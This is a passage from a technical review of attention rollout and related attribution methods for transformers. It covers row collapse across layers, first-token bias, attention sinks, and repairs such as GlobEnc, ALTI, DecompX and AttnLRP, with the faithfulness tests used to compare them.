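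Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but dispute the search for alternative weights. The original weights came from a component trained with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace set theirs directly, separately for each text. Film reviews in their data average 179 tokens, and the classifier reduces each review to one number, so we should expect many sets of weights to give the same result. Finding a second explanation also does not make the first one false.

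Attention weights can show how much each token contributed to an output even when different weights would have produced the same output. Suppose three tokens contribute 1, 1 and 0 per unit of weight. The weights $(0.6,0.2,0.2)$ and $(0.2,0.6,0.2)$ both produce 0.8, but in a model that used the first set, token 1 supplied 0.6 and token 2 supplied 0.2.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained models with attention fixed at uniform weights. On two news datasets, this lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by less than 0.01, so those datasets are poor tests of whether attention explains predictions. For the remaining tasks, they trained a simple network that processes each word in isolation, and weighted its outputs with attention taken from the BiLSTM. When recognising diabetes in hospital records, this network scored 0.753 with the BiLSTM's attention weights,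 0.699 when it learned its own, and 0.404 with uniform ones.

They then trained complete models to make the same predictions as the original model but with attention as different from it as possible. This worked, but the attention differed less than in the text-by-text search, and on three of four tasks the resulting weights were much worse guides for the simple network. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training failed to produce different attention on question answering and on inference between sentences.

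These tests show that learned attention picks out words that are useful for the task. This is weaker than showing faithfulness, because weights that help a second network need not reflect what the first one relied on. The correlation results therefore remain the stronger evidence against reading attention weights as importance scores. If blending before attention causes much of the disagreement, then rollout addresses a real problem, because most of the blending between positions in a transformer happens through attention matrices that rollout can trace. But rollout ignores value vectors and signs, which can make an attention weight misleading even without blending.

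### Many layers make the rows alike

Consider 10 tokens and 12 layers in which every position attends evenly to all ten. Each layer's matrix is $A=0.5\,I+0.5\,U$, where every entry of $U$ is 0.1. Because $U^2=U$, the product is

$$R=A^{12}=2^{-12}I+(1-2^{-12})\,U.$$

A position's own token scores 0.1002 and every other token 0.09998. It no longer makes any practical difference which row we read.

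Biccari and colleagues apply a classical theorem about Markov chains to the general case. For a row-stochastic matrix $P$, the Dobrushin coefficient measures how far apart its two most different rows are:

$$\kappa(P)=1-\min_{i,k}\sum_j\min(P_{ij},P_{kj})=\tfrac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j|P_{ij}-P_{kj}|.$$

The value of $\kappa(A)$ is 0 if all rows of $A$ are identical and 1 if at least one pair of rows has no overlap. In the matrix $A_1$ of the earlier three-token example, rows 1 and 2 are $(0.9,0.05,0.05)$ and $(0.1,0.8,0.1)$. They overlap by $0.1+0.05+0.05=0.2$, which is the smallest overlap of any pair, so $\kappa(A_1)=0.8$.

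Let $v$ be the average of the rows of a rollout matrix $R$ for $n$ tokens. The theorem states that

$$\kappa(R)\;\le\;\max_i\sum_j|R_{ij}-v_j|\;\le\;2\,\frac{n-1}{n}\,\kappa(R).$$

The upper bound follows because $v$ is an average of the rows. A row's distance from $v$ is at most its average distance from all the rows, and each of those distances is at most $2\kappa(R)$. So when $\kappa(R)$ is small, every row is close to the same list of scores, $v$, and the scores barely depend on the position we want to explain.

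The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients, which gives a bound in terms of the layers:

$$\kappa(R)\le\prod_{l=1}^{L}\kappa(A_l)\le\prod_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1+\kappa(W_l)}{2}.$$

Biccari and colleagues state that the bound does not guarantee that rollout loses the differences between its rows as models get deeper. In a model without a mask, the softmax makes every weight positive, so each factor in the bound is below 1, but the factors can approach 1 fast enough for their product to level off above zero. If $\kappa(W_l)=1-2^{-l}$, for example, the factors are 0.75, 0.875, 0.9375 and so on, and their product never drops below 0.57. The differences would decay to zero if $\kappa(W_l)$ stayed below some fixed number less than 1 in every layer.

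The coefficient did decay in their models that predict age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements. They trained models with 3 to 20 layers and measured the coefficient on the rollout matrix averaged over the test set. For comparison, the last column of the table gives $2^{-L}$, the exact value for a model in which all positions of a layer attend in the same way.

| Layers | Measured coefficient | $2^{-L}$ |
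|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 |

At every depth tested, the measured value is less than twice $2^{-L}$. Most of the remaining difference between rows may therefore come from the identity matrix that rollout adds at each layer, whose contribution shrinks with depth. Averaging over many inputs may also have lowered the coefficient somewhat. The models explained about 69% of the variance in age at every depth, so the rows collapsed without any loss of predictive accuracy.

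Because these models average all positions before predicting, similar rows don't harm the ranking. But they are a problem in models that predict from one position. If the row for a sentence's final position is the same as every other row, it can hardly explain what is specific to the prediction made there.

Rows can be identical without being uniform. A matrix that gives every position's whole score to token 1 has a Dobrushin coefficient of 0, as does the uniform matrix. Biccari and colleagues summed the absolute differences between the average row $v$ and a uniform list of scores. The sum was between 0.13 and 0.16 for trained models and about 0.018 for randomly initialised ones. Training therefore changes the scores, but moving 7 or 8% of a trained model's total score would make its average row uniform. They did not compare the Dobrushin coefficients of trained and random models, so we can't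 tell from this experiment how much training contributes to the collapse.

The profile also did not agree well with what drives the predictions. They compared it with an approximation to SHAP, a family of methods that estimate each input's contribution to the model's prediction as a Shapley value. Across all 72 measurements, the rank correlation between the two was close to zero at every depth. Their lists of the top six measurements shared between 50 and 78% of entries on average, compared with about 8% expected by chance. Rollout seems to have found some of the most influential measurements but ordered most of the rest almost arbitrarily. These results come from one cohort with three training runs per depth, and the rollout rankings themselves varied between runs, with rank correlations of roughly 0.65 to 0.80.

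There is a theoretical reason to expect a one-sided relation. Biccari and colleagues consider a function $f(x)=\beta^\top Rx+e(x)$, in which a fixed rollout matrix mixes the inputs linearly and $e$ covers everything else. For independent inputs with mean zero, the average size of input $j$'s Shapley value is at most

$$\max_i|\beta_i|\; s_j\;\mathbb{E}|X_j|+2\max_x|e(x)|,$$

where $s_j$ is its column sum in $R$. If $e$ is small, an input with a low rollout score cannot matter much, but one with a high score may still not matter at all, because positive and negative terms in $\beta$ can cancel. And nothing ensures that $e$ is small in a transformer, where it would have to absorb the MLPs and all the other omissions.

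Barbero and colleagues prove a bound of similar form for the transformer itself. The sensitivity of a final vector to an input vector is at most a sum over attention paths, multiplied by a constant for each layer. The sum is close to rollout's but weights the heads and the residual term differently, and the bound leaves out influence through the QK computation. If the constant is 2 per layer, the sum is multiplied by 4,096 over 12 layers, so even a low sum may not rule out a large influence.

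### The pull towards the first token

In models that generate text, the common profile has a predictable shape. Take two tokens with even attention. Position 1 can attend only to itself, and position 2 attends to both, so

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.25&0.75\end{pmatrix}.$$

In every layer, token 2 keeps three quarters of its own score. The rest moves to token 1, and none of it moves back. After 12 layers, token 2 has $0.75^{12}$, or about 3%, of the score in its own row, and token 1 has the other 97%.

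For the five tokens of "the key to the cabinets", the same calculation gives the first "the" 91%, "key" 7% and "cabinets" 0.2%. Each position in this model attends equally to every token the mask allows, so the ranking comes entirely from the mask.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove that this happens for unequal weights too. They study a model with one attention head per layer and no residual stream or MLPs, and assume that the learned matrices stay within fixed bounds. As layers are added, the product of the attention matrices converges to a matrix that assigns all weight to token 1, and every other token's share shrinks at least exponentially. Limiting each position to a window of recent tokens slows this convergence but doesn't stop it. If all positions can see the first $K$ tokens, the combined share of those $K$ tokens converges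 to 100%. Rollout's identity term also slows the convergence. Without it, token 2 in the example above would keep $0.5^{12}$, or 0.02%, instead of 3%.

Some of this bias comes from the model rather than from rollout. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, points out that every later position can draw on the first token, while the first token receives nothing new through attention. Early tokens therefore have more routes to the output, but how much information travels along those routes depends on the value vectors. Wu and colleagues' formula has one factor for the accumulated attention and another for how the value matrices transform the content, and rollout keeps only the attention factor.

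Abnar and Zuidema warn of this bias and recommend normalising by the receptive field of attention, but they give no formula. On the simplest reading, we divide each of the five final scores by the number of positions that can attend to the token and then rescale, but this still leaves "the" with 87%. Correcting the weights inside each layer cannot stop the drift either if the rows still sum to 1, because the only entry in the first row must then be 1. Dividing by the scores that uniform attention would produce removes the bias in this example, but it assumes that the model's own tendency to weight early tokens more heavily carries no information.

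### Attention sinks

Attention sinks in trained models strengthen rollout's pull toward the first token. Barbero and colleagues found that in a typical prompt to Llama 405B, almost 80% of the attention went to the first token, which marks the start of the text. If every position gives that token 0.8 of its attention, rollout moves 0.4 of the remaining score there in each layer. After 12 layers, all the other tokens together hold $0.6^{12}$, or about 0.2%, of the score.

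Li and colleagues trace the first token's role as an attention sink in Llama-2-7B to the mask, and the token's meaning has little to do with it. The first position attends only to itself, so its value vector is not averaged with others and varies more across inputs than the vectors at later positions. A few MLP neurons respond strongly to this and enlarge particular entries of the vector, which then attract attention in the next layer. When Li and colleagues prevented the token at index 10 from attending to any earlier position, it also became a sink.

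Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they let a head do almost nothing. Attention weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute still has to put its weight somewhere, and a token with a short value vector adds little to the head's output. To test this, they changed one word in a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The effect spread much further across other positions when they removed the opening marker.

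A high rollout score for a sink mostly reflects how little the heads took from any token, so it is easy to misread as a sign that the output contains a lot of the first token. The marker still affects what the model computes, since removing it makes the attention maps much smoother, and an ablation could therefore also rank it as important. But it matters because it holds attention, and its score doesn't show which word of the text determined the prediction.

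Liang and colleagues plotted rollout maps for three encoders (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) and three models that generate text from left to right (Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2). In all six, a few unimportant tokens received nearly all of the score, and the maps of two different texts looked much alike. The causal mask cannot fully explain this, because the encoders don't have one.

They then sorted the paths by how many times they pass through attention instead of staying in the residual stream. For $L$ layers, the unhalved product expands to

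$$\prod_{l}(I+W_l)=I+\sum_l W_l+\sum_{l<m}W_mW_l+\cdots+W_L\cdots W_1.$$

Sinks were weakest in the first sum, whose paths use attention once, and stronger in the second. We would expect this if each additional attention step gives a path another chance to land on the sink. But rollout gives the first sum very little weight. It accounts for 12 of the 4,096 combinations (0.3%) in a 12-layer model, and about one part in ten million in the 28-layer Qwen2-1.5B.

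Liang and colleagues measured how much the maps reveal about a text by training an image classifier to recognise which of 1,000 sentences a map came from. They trained it on maps from Llama and Gemma models and tested it on maps from Qwen2-1.5B. It identified 27.9% of the sentences from rollout maps, 52.6% from the single-step term and 76.5% from the three-step term. They had set the most extreme entries in every map to zero beforehand, so a few bright columns hiding the rest do not fully explain rollout's lower accuracy. Guessing would identify only 0.1% of the sentences, so rollout maps dominated by sinks still retain some information about the text.

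### Connections that the model had closed

Some models save computation by letting each position attend only to the positions that seem most relevant and setting all other weights to zero. Rollout can still give a score to a pair of positions whose weight was set to zero. It halves each attention weight to account for the residual connection, then multiplies the weights along each path. If position 3 can't attend to token 1 but gives position 2 a weight of 0.6, and position 2 gave token 1 a weight of 0.6 in the layer below, the path through position 2 adds $0.3\times0.3=0.09$ to token 1's score.

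Chen and Nordling measured how much score rollout gives to pairs of regions that the model masks. They used RhythmFormer, which estimates a person's pulse from small changes of skin colour in a video of the face. In each of its six attention layers, a region of the video can attend to only 40 selected regions out of 320 or 640. They computed rollout for 141 clips of 12 people on a grid of 64 image areas. Every pair of areas that the model masked in at least one layer had a score above zero. These pairs held about 48% of the total score between different areas, and their median score was 0.0106, compared with 0.0192 for pairs that no layer masked.

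Chen and Nordling call this "leakage", and it makes the maps look worse. With the selected attention weights, the share of the rollout map on skin was 0.57, compared with 0.67 with the coarser scores that the model uses to make the selection. For raw attention, selection instead raised the share from 0.35 to 0.59.

Yet rollout matched raw attention on a test of faithfulness. Chen and Nordling masked groups of pixels one at a time and checked whether masking higher-scoring groups changed the predicted pulse signal more. On a scale from −1 to 1, both methods had a median of 0.85. One explanation is that much of the supposed leakage is real influence. A zero in one layer closes only that layer's direct connection, and information can still pass through a third area or through another layer where the connection is open. The share of a map that falls on skin measures how plausible the map is to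 someone who knows where a pulse is visible, and the model may well use areas outside the skin. But the result comes from a single model and dataset, and since raw attention scored just as well, it provides no evidence that multiplying the layers together made the explanation more faithful.

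## Can attention rollout be repaired?

A forward pass already computes most of what rollout leaves out, including the value vectors, the actual size of the residual stream and the MLP outputs. Since 2020, researchers have used this information to repair rollout. The first repairs keep the matrix product but put better numbers into the matrices. Later ones carry whole vectors through the network or work backwards from the output, and eventually keep little of rollout.

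### Measuring what a head moves

For each position $j$ that a head attends to, it adds the vector $a_{ij}\,x_jW_{OV}$ to position $i$. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, replace the attention weight with the length of this vector:

$$\|a_{ij}\,x_jW_{OV}\|=a_{ij}\,\|x_jW_{OV}\|.$$

A token with a large weight but a short transformed vector now gets a low score. "Attention is Not Only a Weight" applied the measure to 992 Wikipedia passages in the 12-layer version of BERT. In the head where the transformed vectors' lengths varied most, they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66, so the same attention weight could move 13 times as much from one token as from another. Averaged over all heads, the standard deviation of the lengths was 22% of their mean, so the correction is usually much smaller.

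Vector length matters most for attention sinks. BERT gives a lot of attention to the separator, a marker at the end of each paragraph, but the separator's contributions were small despite its large weights. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator and only −0.06 for ordinary words. BERT also seems to reduce the contribution of common words by giving them shorter vectors. Rarer words tended to have longer transformed vectors (rank correlation 0.75), whereas rarity had almost no relation to attention weight (0.06).

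In *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021), the same researchers added the residual stream and normalisation. Before normalisation, the part of position $i$'s new vector that comes from position $j$ is

$$z_{i\leftarrow j}=\sum_h a^h_{ij}\,x_jW^h_{OV}+[\,i=j\,]\,x_i,$$

where the last term is the unchanged copy and counts only for $j=i$. BERT normalises after each block instead of before it. If we hold the divisor fixed at its value for the complete vector, we can normalise each part separately, and the parts still sum to the normalised vector apart from a constant. The researchers found that only a small share of the result came from other positions. BERT mostly preserves each position's vector, whereas rollout assumes an even split.

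### Better numbers in the same product

These measures describe one layer. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) extends them to the end of the layer by adding the second residual connection and the second normalisation. It puts the lengths of the resulting vectors into a matrix for each layer and multiplies the matrices as rollout does. It doesn't need to add an identity matrix, because the lengths already include the residual stream. GlobEnc leaves out the MLP's output, because a nonlinear function of a sum doesn't split into one term per token. The MLP affects the scores only through the divisor of the second normalisation.

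To see what each component adds, they compared several versions with a gradient-based score, which multiplies each input embedding by the gradient of the output. The table gives each version's average rank correlation with that score for BERT on three classification tasks.

| Numbers in the layer matrices | Film reviews | Inference | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights, even split (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
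| Attention weights, measured split | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, even split | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths with the actual residual | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, plus first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Replacing the weights with lengths and replacing the even split with a measured one each help on their own. Including only the first normalisation undoes nearly all of the gain, and including the second as well restores it, perhaps because the two rescale the same entries in opposite directions. Leaving out both lowers the correlation by only 0.03 to 0.06. But the correlation is with another explanation method, so a high value shows that the two methods agree, and both could be wrong.

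Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, object that length ignores direction. Suppose three tokens contribute the vectors $(4,0)$, $(0,3)$ and $(0,-3)$ to one position. The sum is $(4,0)$, yet by length the second and third tokens account for 60% of the contributions. Their method, ALTI, instead measures how close each contribution is to the sum. With $t_{ij}$ for the normalised part from position $j$ and $y_i$ for the attention block's output, the entry for a pair of positions is

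$$c_{ij}=\frac{\max\bigl(0,\;\|y_i\|_1-\|y_i-t_{ij}\|_1\bigr)}{\sum_k\max\bigl(0,\;\|y_i\|_1-\|y_i-t_{ik}\|_1\bigr)}.$$

The notation $\|\cdot\|_1$ means the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. ALTI uses this instead of ordinary length because squaring lets a few unusually large entries dominate. In the example, the first token gets a score of 1 and the other two get 0. These scores describe the output well, but they don't show what would happen if a token were removed. Deleting only the second token would change the sum to $(4,-3)$, even though its score is 0.

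Each row of ALTI's matrices sums to 1, and multiplying the matrices across layers gives the token scores. Ferrando and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring tokens and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell, averaged over several amounts of deletion. When BERT had to choose between a singular and a plural verb, the average fall was 0.108 for rollout, 0.251 for GlobEnc, 0.317 for the best gradient-based method and 0.372 for ALTI. On film reviews, it was 0.074 for rollout, 0.174 for GlobEnc and 0.317 for ALTI.

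A further comparison isolates the reason. With the same rollout product and ordinary length throughout, switching from the length of each contribution to its closeness raised the result for verbs from 0.273 to 0.374. Much of rollout's weakness in these tests therefore came from the numbers in the matrices, not from multiplying them. ALTI still ignores the MLPs and the classifier on top of the model, so it gives the same scores for every class. It also sets any contribution that points away from the output to zero. (Information Flow Routes, a later circuit method, reuses ALTI's measure of closeness.)

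*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023), which Zuidema co-wrote, accounts for the MLP with an intervention. It sets one position's value vector to zero in a single layer and measures how much that layer's output changes at every other position. However, it also uses rollout to combine the per-layer scores into scores for the whole model.

### Carrying whole vectors

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023) argue in *DecompX* that the product itself loses information, because it allows only one number for each pair of positions. In the earlier example, "the key to the cabinets", suppose that after layer 1 the vector at "to" contains $(0,1)$ from the opening "the" and $(1,0)$ from "key". A head in layer 2 then copies only the first coordinate to the final position, so nothing from "the" reaches it. But both parts have length 1, so a method that stores lengths credits the two words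 equally.

DecompX keeps the parts as vectors. At every layer, it splits the vector at position $i$ into one part $x_{i\leftarrow k}$ for each input token $k$, and passes each part through the model's own matrices. The attention step is

$$z_{i\leftarrow k}=\sum_h\sum_j a^h_{ij}\,x_{j\leftarrow k}\,W^h_{OV}.$$

The residual connection adds the old part $x_{i\leftarrow k}$, and normalisation again divides each part by the complete vector's divisor. For the MLP, DecompX replaces each neuron's activation function $f$ with a straight line through the origin with slope $f(\zeta)/\zeta$, where $\zeta$ is the neuron's actual total input. The line gives the correct output for that input, and DecompX multiplies each token's part by the same slope. The model's biases belong to no token, so DecompX divides them among the parts according to how strongly each part aligns with them. After the classifier,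 every token has a positive or negative score for each class, and the scores for a class sum to the model's actual logit for that class.

Scores can sum to the correct output without each one equaling its token's effect. For example, the earlier neuron outputs $\max(0,s-0.8)$ and receives a signal of 0.5 from each of two tokens. DecompX divides the bias of −0.8 equally between the tokens, so each scores $0.5-0.4=0.1$, and the scores sum to the neuron's output of 0.2. But deleting either token would reduce the output to 0, so each token's effect is 0.2, twice its score.

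DecompX still sums over paths. In a model without MLPs and normalisation, the part that comes from token $k$ is the sum over all paths from $k$ of

$$(\text{product of attention weights})\times x_k\,W_{OV}\,W'_{OV}\cdots,$$

with one OV matrix for each attention step. If the OV transformations changed nothing and each layer mixed attention and residual stream equally, this would reduce to $R_{ik}\,x_k$, where $R_{ik}$ is the rollout score. Rollout is therefore a special case, but DecompX itself never forms a matrix of scores for a layer, and it is reasonable to say that the repair stops being rollout here.

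In their tests on film reviews, masking the highest-scoring tokens lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 0.627 with DecompX, 0.416 with ALTI and 0.307 with GlobEnc. Adding MLPs to GlobEnc raised its result only to 0.326. When they removed components from DecompX one at a time, leaving out the classifier worsened the results most, as expected for a test that concerns one class. But even without the classifier, MLPs and biases, carrying vectors worked better than GlobEnc's product of lengths, which supports their objection to using single numbers.

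To provide this extra detail, DecompX holds a separate vector for every pair of position and input token, so its time and memory use, relative to a normal forward pass, grows with the number of tokens. Modarressi and colleagues did not have the resources to test it on GPT-2. Like every repair so far, DecompX also takes the attention weights as given, so it misses any effect a token has by changing where a head attends.

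### Choosing which output to explain

Gradients offer another way to include the output, and one that keeps rollout's product. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, weight each entry of the attention matrices by its gradient, which measures how much the score of a chosen class would change if that attention weight increased slightly. A simpler version, from *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2021), uses the layer matrices

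$$A_l=I+\frac1H\sum_h\bigl(a^h\odot\nabla a^h\bigr)^{+}.$$

Here $\nabla a^h$ contains the gradients, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative entries to zero. (In the 2020 version, a relevance score that also takes account of the later layers replaces the attention weight $a^h$.)

The gradient brings back much of what attention weights leave out. Because a head's output is a weighted sum of the vectors $x_jW_{OV}$, the gradient for one weight is

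$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_{ij}}=(x_jW_{OV})\cdot g_i,$$

where $y$ is the chosen output and $g_i$ is its gradient with respect to the head's output at position $i$. A short value vector gives a small gradient, and so does a vector that later layers ignore.

In the earlier example, "key" and "cabinets" had equal attention weights but opposite effects on the choice of "is" over "are". Multiplying each weight by its gradient recovers these contributions, +2.0 for "key" and −1.6 for "cabinets". The method then replaces the negative value with zero, leaving 2.0 and 0. If we ask about "are" instead, the signs reverse and the method leaves 0 and 1.6. The scores now depend on the output, but they still never show that "cabinets" counts against "is".

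Chefer and colleagues tested the 2020 version on an image classifier. They masked pixels from the highest-scoring to the lowest and measured the area under the accuracy curve, which should be small if the scores are good. The area was 20.05% for rollout and 17.03% for their method. Their maps also matched the outlines of objects better, with an overlap of 61.95% compared with 55.42%, though that measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. When they used only the last attention layer, without the product across layers, the area was 18.01% and the overlap was 59.93%. Most of the improvement over rollout therefore came from the gradients and relevance scores, and the product added less.

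Adding the identity matrix is harder to justify here than in rollout, because the rows no longer sum to 1 and the balance between the residual stream and attention depends on the scale of the output. In the simpler version, multiplying the chosen logit by ten makes every attention entry ten times larger but leaves the identity matrix unchanged. This can change the ranking of the tokens even though the model still processes them in the same way.

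### Passing relevance backwards

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) does without the attention graph. It starts with the logit to be explained, calls this quantity relevance, and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn until it reaches the tokens. The guiding principle is conservation, which requires the total relevance to be the same in every layer:

$$\sum_t R^{0}_t=\sum_t R^{1}_t=\dots=\sum_t R^{L}_t=\text{logit}.$$

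In a linear layer with inputs $z_i$ and weights $w_{ij}$, each input receives relevance in proportion to what it added to the output:

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z_iw_{ij}}{z_j+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j.$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a neuron's output of 2, and the neuron has a relevance of 2, the inputs receive relevances of 3 and −1. An activation function with one input and one output passes all its relevance to that input.

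Attention and normalisation don't fit this scheme. An attention head multiplies an attention weight by a value, and both depend on the input. If the weight is 0.4 and the value is 5, the output is 2.0. Multiplying each factor by its gradient assigns 2.0 to both, for a total of 4.0. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that this doubling happens in general for products of functions that conserve relevance on their own.

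Normalisation makes almost all of the relevance disappear. If we double a vector after subtracting its mean, the standard deviation also doubles, so the normalised result stays the same. Because scaling the input has no effect on the result, input times gradient sums to almost zero.

*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) was an early application of LRP to transformers, but it stopped at the attention heads and gave no scores to input tokens. Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method restores conservation by rescaling the relevance after each product. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) instead treats the attention weights and the divisor in normalisation as constants, so the value receives the whole 2.0 and normalisation becomes a linear step.

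With these rules and the rule for activation functions, LRP amounts to the same linear calculation as DecompX, apart from the biases. Passing a neuron's relevance on unchanged is equivalent to using the slope $f(\zeta)/\zeta$. LRP therefore shares DecompX's main gap, which is that it leaves out how tokens influence where heads attend. But LRP computes all the token scores in one backward pass, whereas DecompX carries a vector for each token up through the model.

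### AttnLRP and its successors

*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) closes this gap by dividing the relevance of each product equally between its factors. In the example, the value and the attention weight each receive 1.0. The attention weight's share continues through the softmax to the queries and keys, and then to the tokens that helped determine where the head attended. If an earlier layer used "the" to mark "key" as a noun, "the" can now receive credit for that.

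The softmax needs a rule of its own. With attention scores $x_i$ and resulting weights $s_i$, AttnLRP uses

$$R^{\text{score}}_i=x_i\Bigl(R_i-s_i\sum_jR_j\Bigr).$$

Attention scores of 2 and 0 give softmax weights of 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1, its score receives $2\times(1-0.88)=0.24$ and the other score receives nothing. Achtibat and colleagues assign the missing 0.76 to a hidden bias, because a softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero. The tokens' relevances therefore no longer have to sum to the logit. The rule is also somewhat arbitrary, because raising both scores by 1 leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes the scores' relevances to 0.36 and −0.12.

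The AttnLRP paper compares AttnLRP with other methods by masking tokens in order of their scores, once from the highest and once from the lowest. The area between the two resulting curves is large when the scores rank important tokens above unimportant ones, and negative when they tend to do the reverse.

| Method | Images (ViT-B-16) | Film reviews (LLaMa 2-7b) | Next word (LLaMa 2-7b) |
|---|---|---|---|
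| Random scores | 0.01 | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Rollout | 1.31 | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Rollout with gradients (2021 version) | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| LRP with constant attention | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On the language model, rollout did worse than random scores. Its bias towards the first tokens and attention sinks would explain this. Adding gradients to the same matrix product raised the next-word result from −3.49 to 9.79, most of the way to AttnLRP's. This is good evidence that rollout can be repaired to a considerable extent without changing its structure, although the repaired version needs a backward pass.

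On images, the comparison overstates the benefit of the new treatment of attention, because AttnLRP also used a different rule for linear layers, which reduces noise. When Achtibat and colleagues applied the same rule to the older LRP method, its result rose from 2.53 to 6.06, close to AttnLRP's 6.19. In their own tests on image models, Mehri and colleagues found that the 2021 gradient version of rollout did better than both DecompX and AttnLRP.

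Unlike rollout, LRP can also identify which neurons are relevant to a prediction, because it assigns relevance to every neuron on the way to the input. Achtibat and colleagues applied it to Phi-1.5, a small language model that completes "Ice bears live in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons, in layer 17, responded to text about cold. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model continued with "treats of the candy store". This shows that the neurons can steer the output, but because the experiment changed both at once, it doesn't show how much the original answer depended on the cold-related neuron.

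More recent work has made the choice of method less clear. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared AttnLRP, the older LRP and ALTI-Logit on 29,000 sentences with subject-verb agreement. ALTI-Logit extends ALTI by splitting a chosen logit into contributions from each attention and MLP block. It uses products of ALTI's matrices to trace the attention contributions back to the tokens, but leaves the MLP contributions at the position where they arise.

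They explained the difference between the logits of the two verb forms and checked how highly each method ranked the subject. They scored each method by the average of one divided by the subject's rank, so a method that always ranked the subject first would score 1.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP, constant attention | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
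| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.76 |

ALTI-Logit was best on both GPT-2 models and AttnLRP on both Llama models. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. In their Llama examples, ALTI-Logit gave a high score to the start-of-text token as well as to the subject, so attention sinks may partly explain it. The benchmark also assumes that a model which chooses the right verb relied on the subject. This is probably true for these sentences, but nobody verified it for each one by intervening on the model.

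The same paper makes LRP easier to run. Its software treats certain quantities as constants in the backward pass and multiplies the resulting gradients by the activations, which gives the same scores as the explicit rules. This ran AttnLRP 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses the same approach with models that forecast time series. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts AttnLRP's rules for models that process several kinds of input. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that software records during a forward pass, so researchers don't have to write new rules for each architecture.

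In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that the rules in earlier versions of LRP violate conservation because they ignore positional encoding, the part of a transformer that represents the order of the tokens. They propose attributing relevance to position as well.

Conservation also doesn't determine how to divide relevance among the factors of a product. AttnLRP splits it equally, so each factor of $abc$ gets a third. But if the software computes $ab$ first and then multiplies by $c$, $a$ and $b$ get a quarter each and $c$ gets half, even though the model's output is the same. None of these rules guarantees agreement with ablation either. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) examines how LRP differs from the effect of removing one token at a time.

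## How well do rollout scores match what the model relies on?

Rollout assumes that information moves in proportion to attention weights, and no derivation can show that this is true of a trained model. Researchers therefore compare rollout scores with how the output changes when they change the input. The results vary widely, partly because the models and tests differ.

### How the tests work

One kind of test gives every token a reference score and measures the rank correlation between these scores and those from the method being tested. The reference may be a blank-out score, which is the change in the probability of the correct answer when an "unknown" marker replaces the token, or the size of the output's gradient with respect to the token's embedding. These two references can rank the same tokens differently because blank-out removes a token completely, while the gradient measures the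 response to a very small change in its embedding.

Both references treat tokens one at a time, which is a problem when the input is redundant. Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) point out in *ATMAN* that an object in an image usually covers several patches. Hiding one patch of a panda leaves others that still show a panda, so the hidden patch looks unimportant. Their method therefore suppresses a patch together with the patches most similar to it.

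Deletion and insertion tests deal with redundancy by removing tokens cumulatively. In a deletion test, the experimenter replaces the highest-scoring parts of the input first, then the next highest, and records the model's output after each step. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred input and restores the parts in the same order. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, define the two scores for an image with $N$ pixels as

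$$\text{deletion}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}f_t\bigl(I^{(k)}_{\text{del}}\bigr),\qquad \text{insertion}=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^{N}f_t\bigl(I^{(k)}_{\text{ins}}\bigr),$$

where $f_t$ is the probability of the class being explained, and the two images are those after $k$ replacements or $k$ restorations. Each score is the area under a curve. A good ranking gives a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

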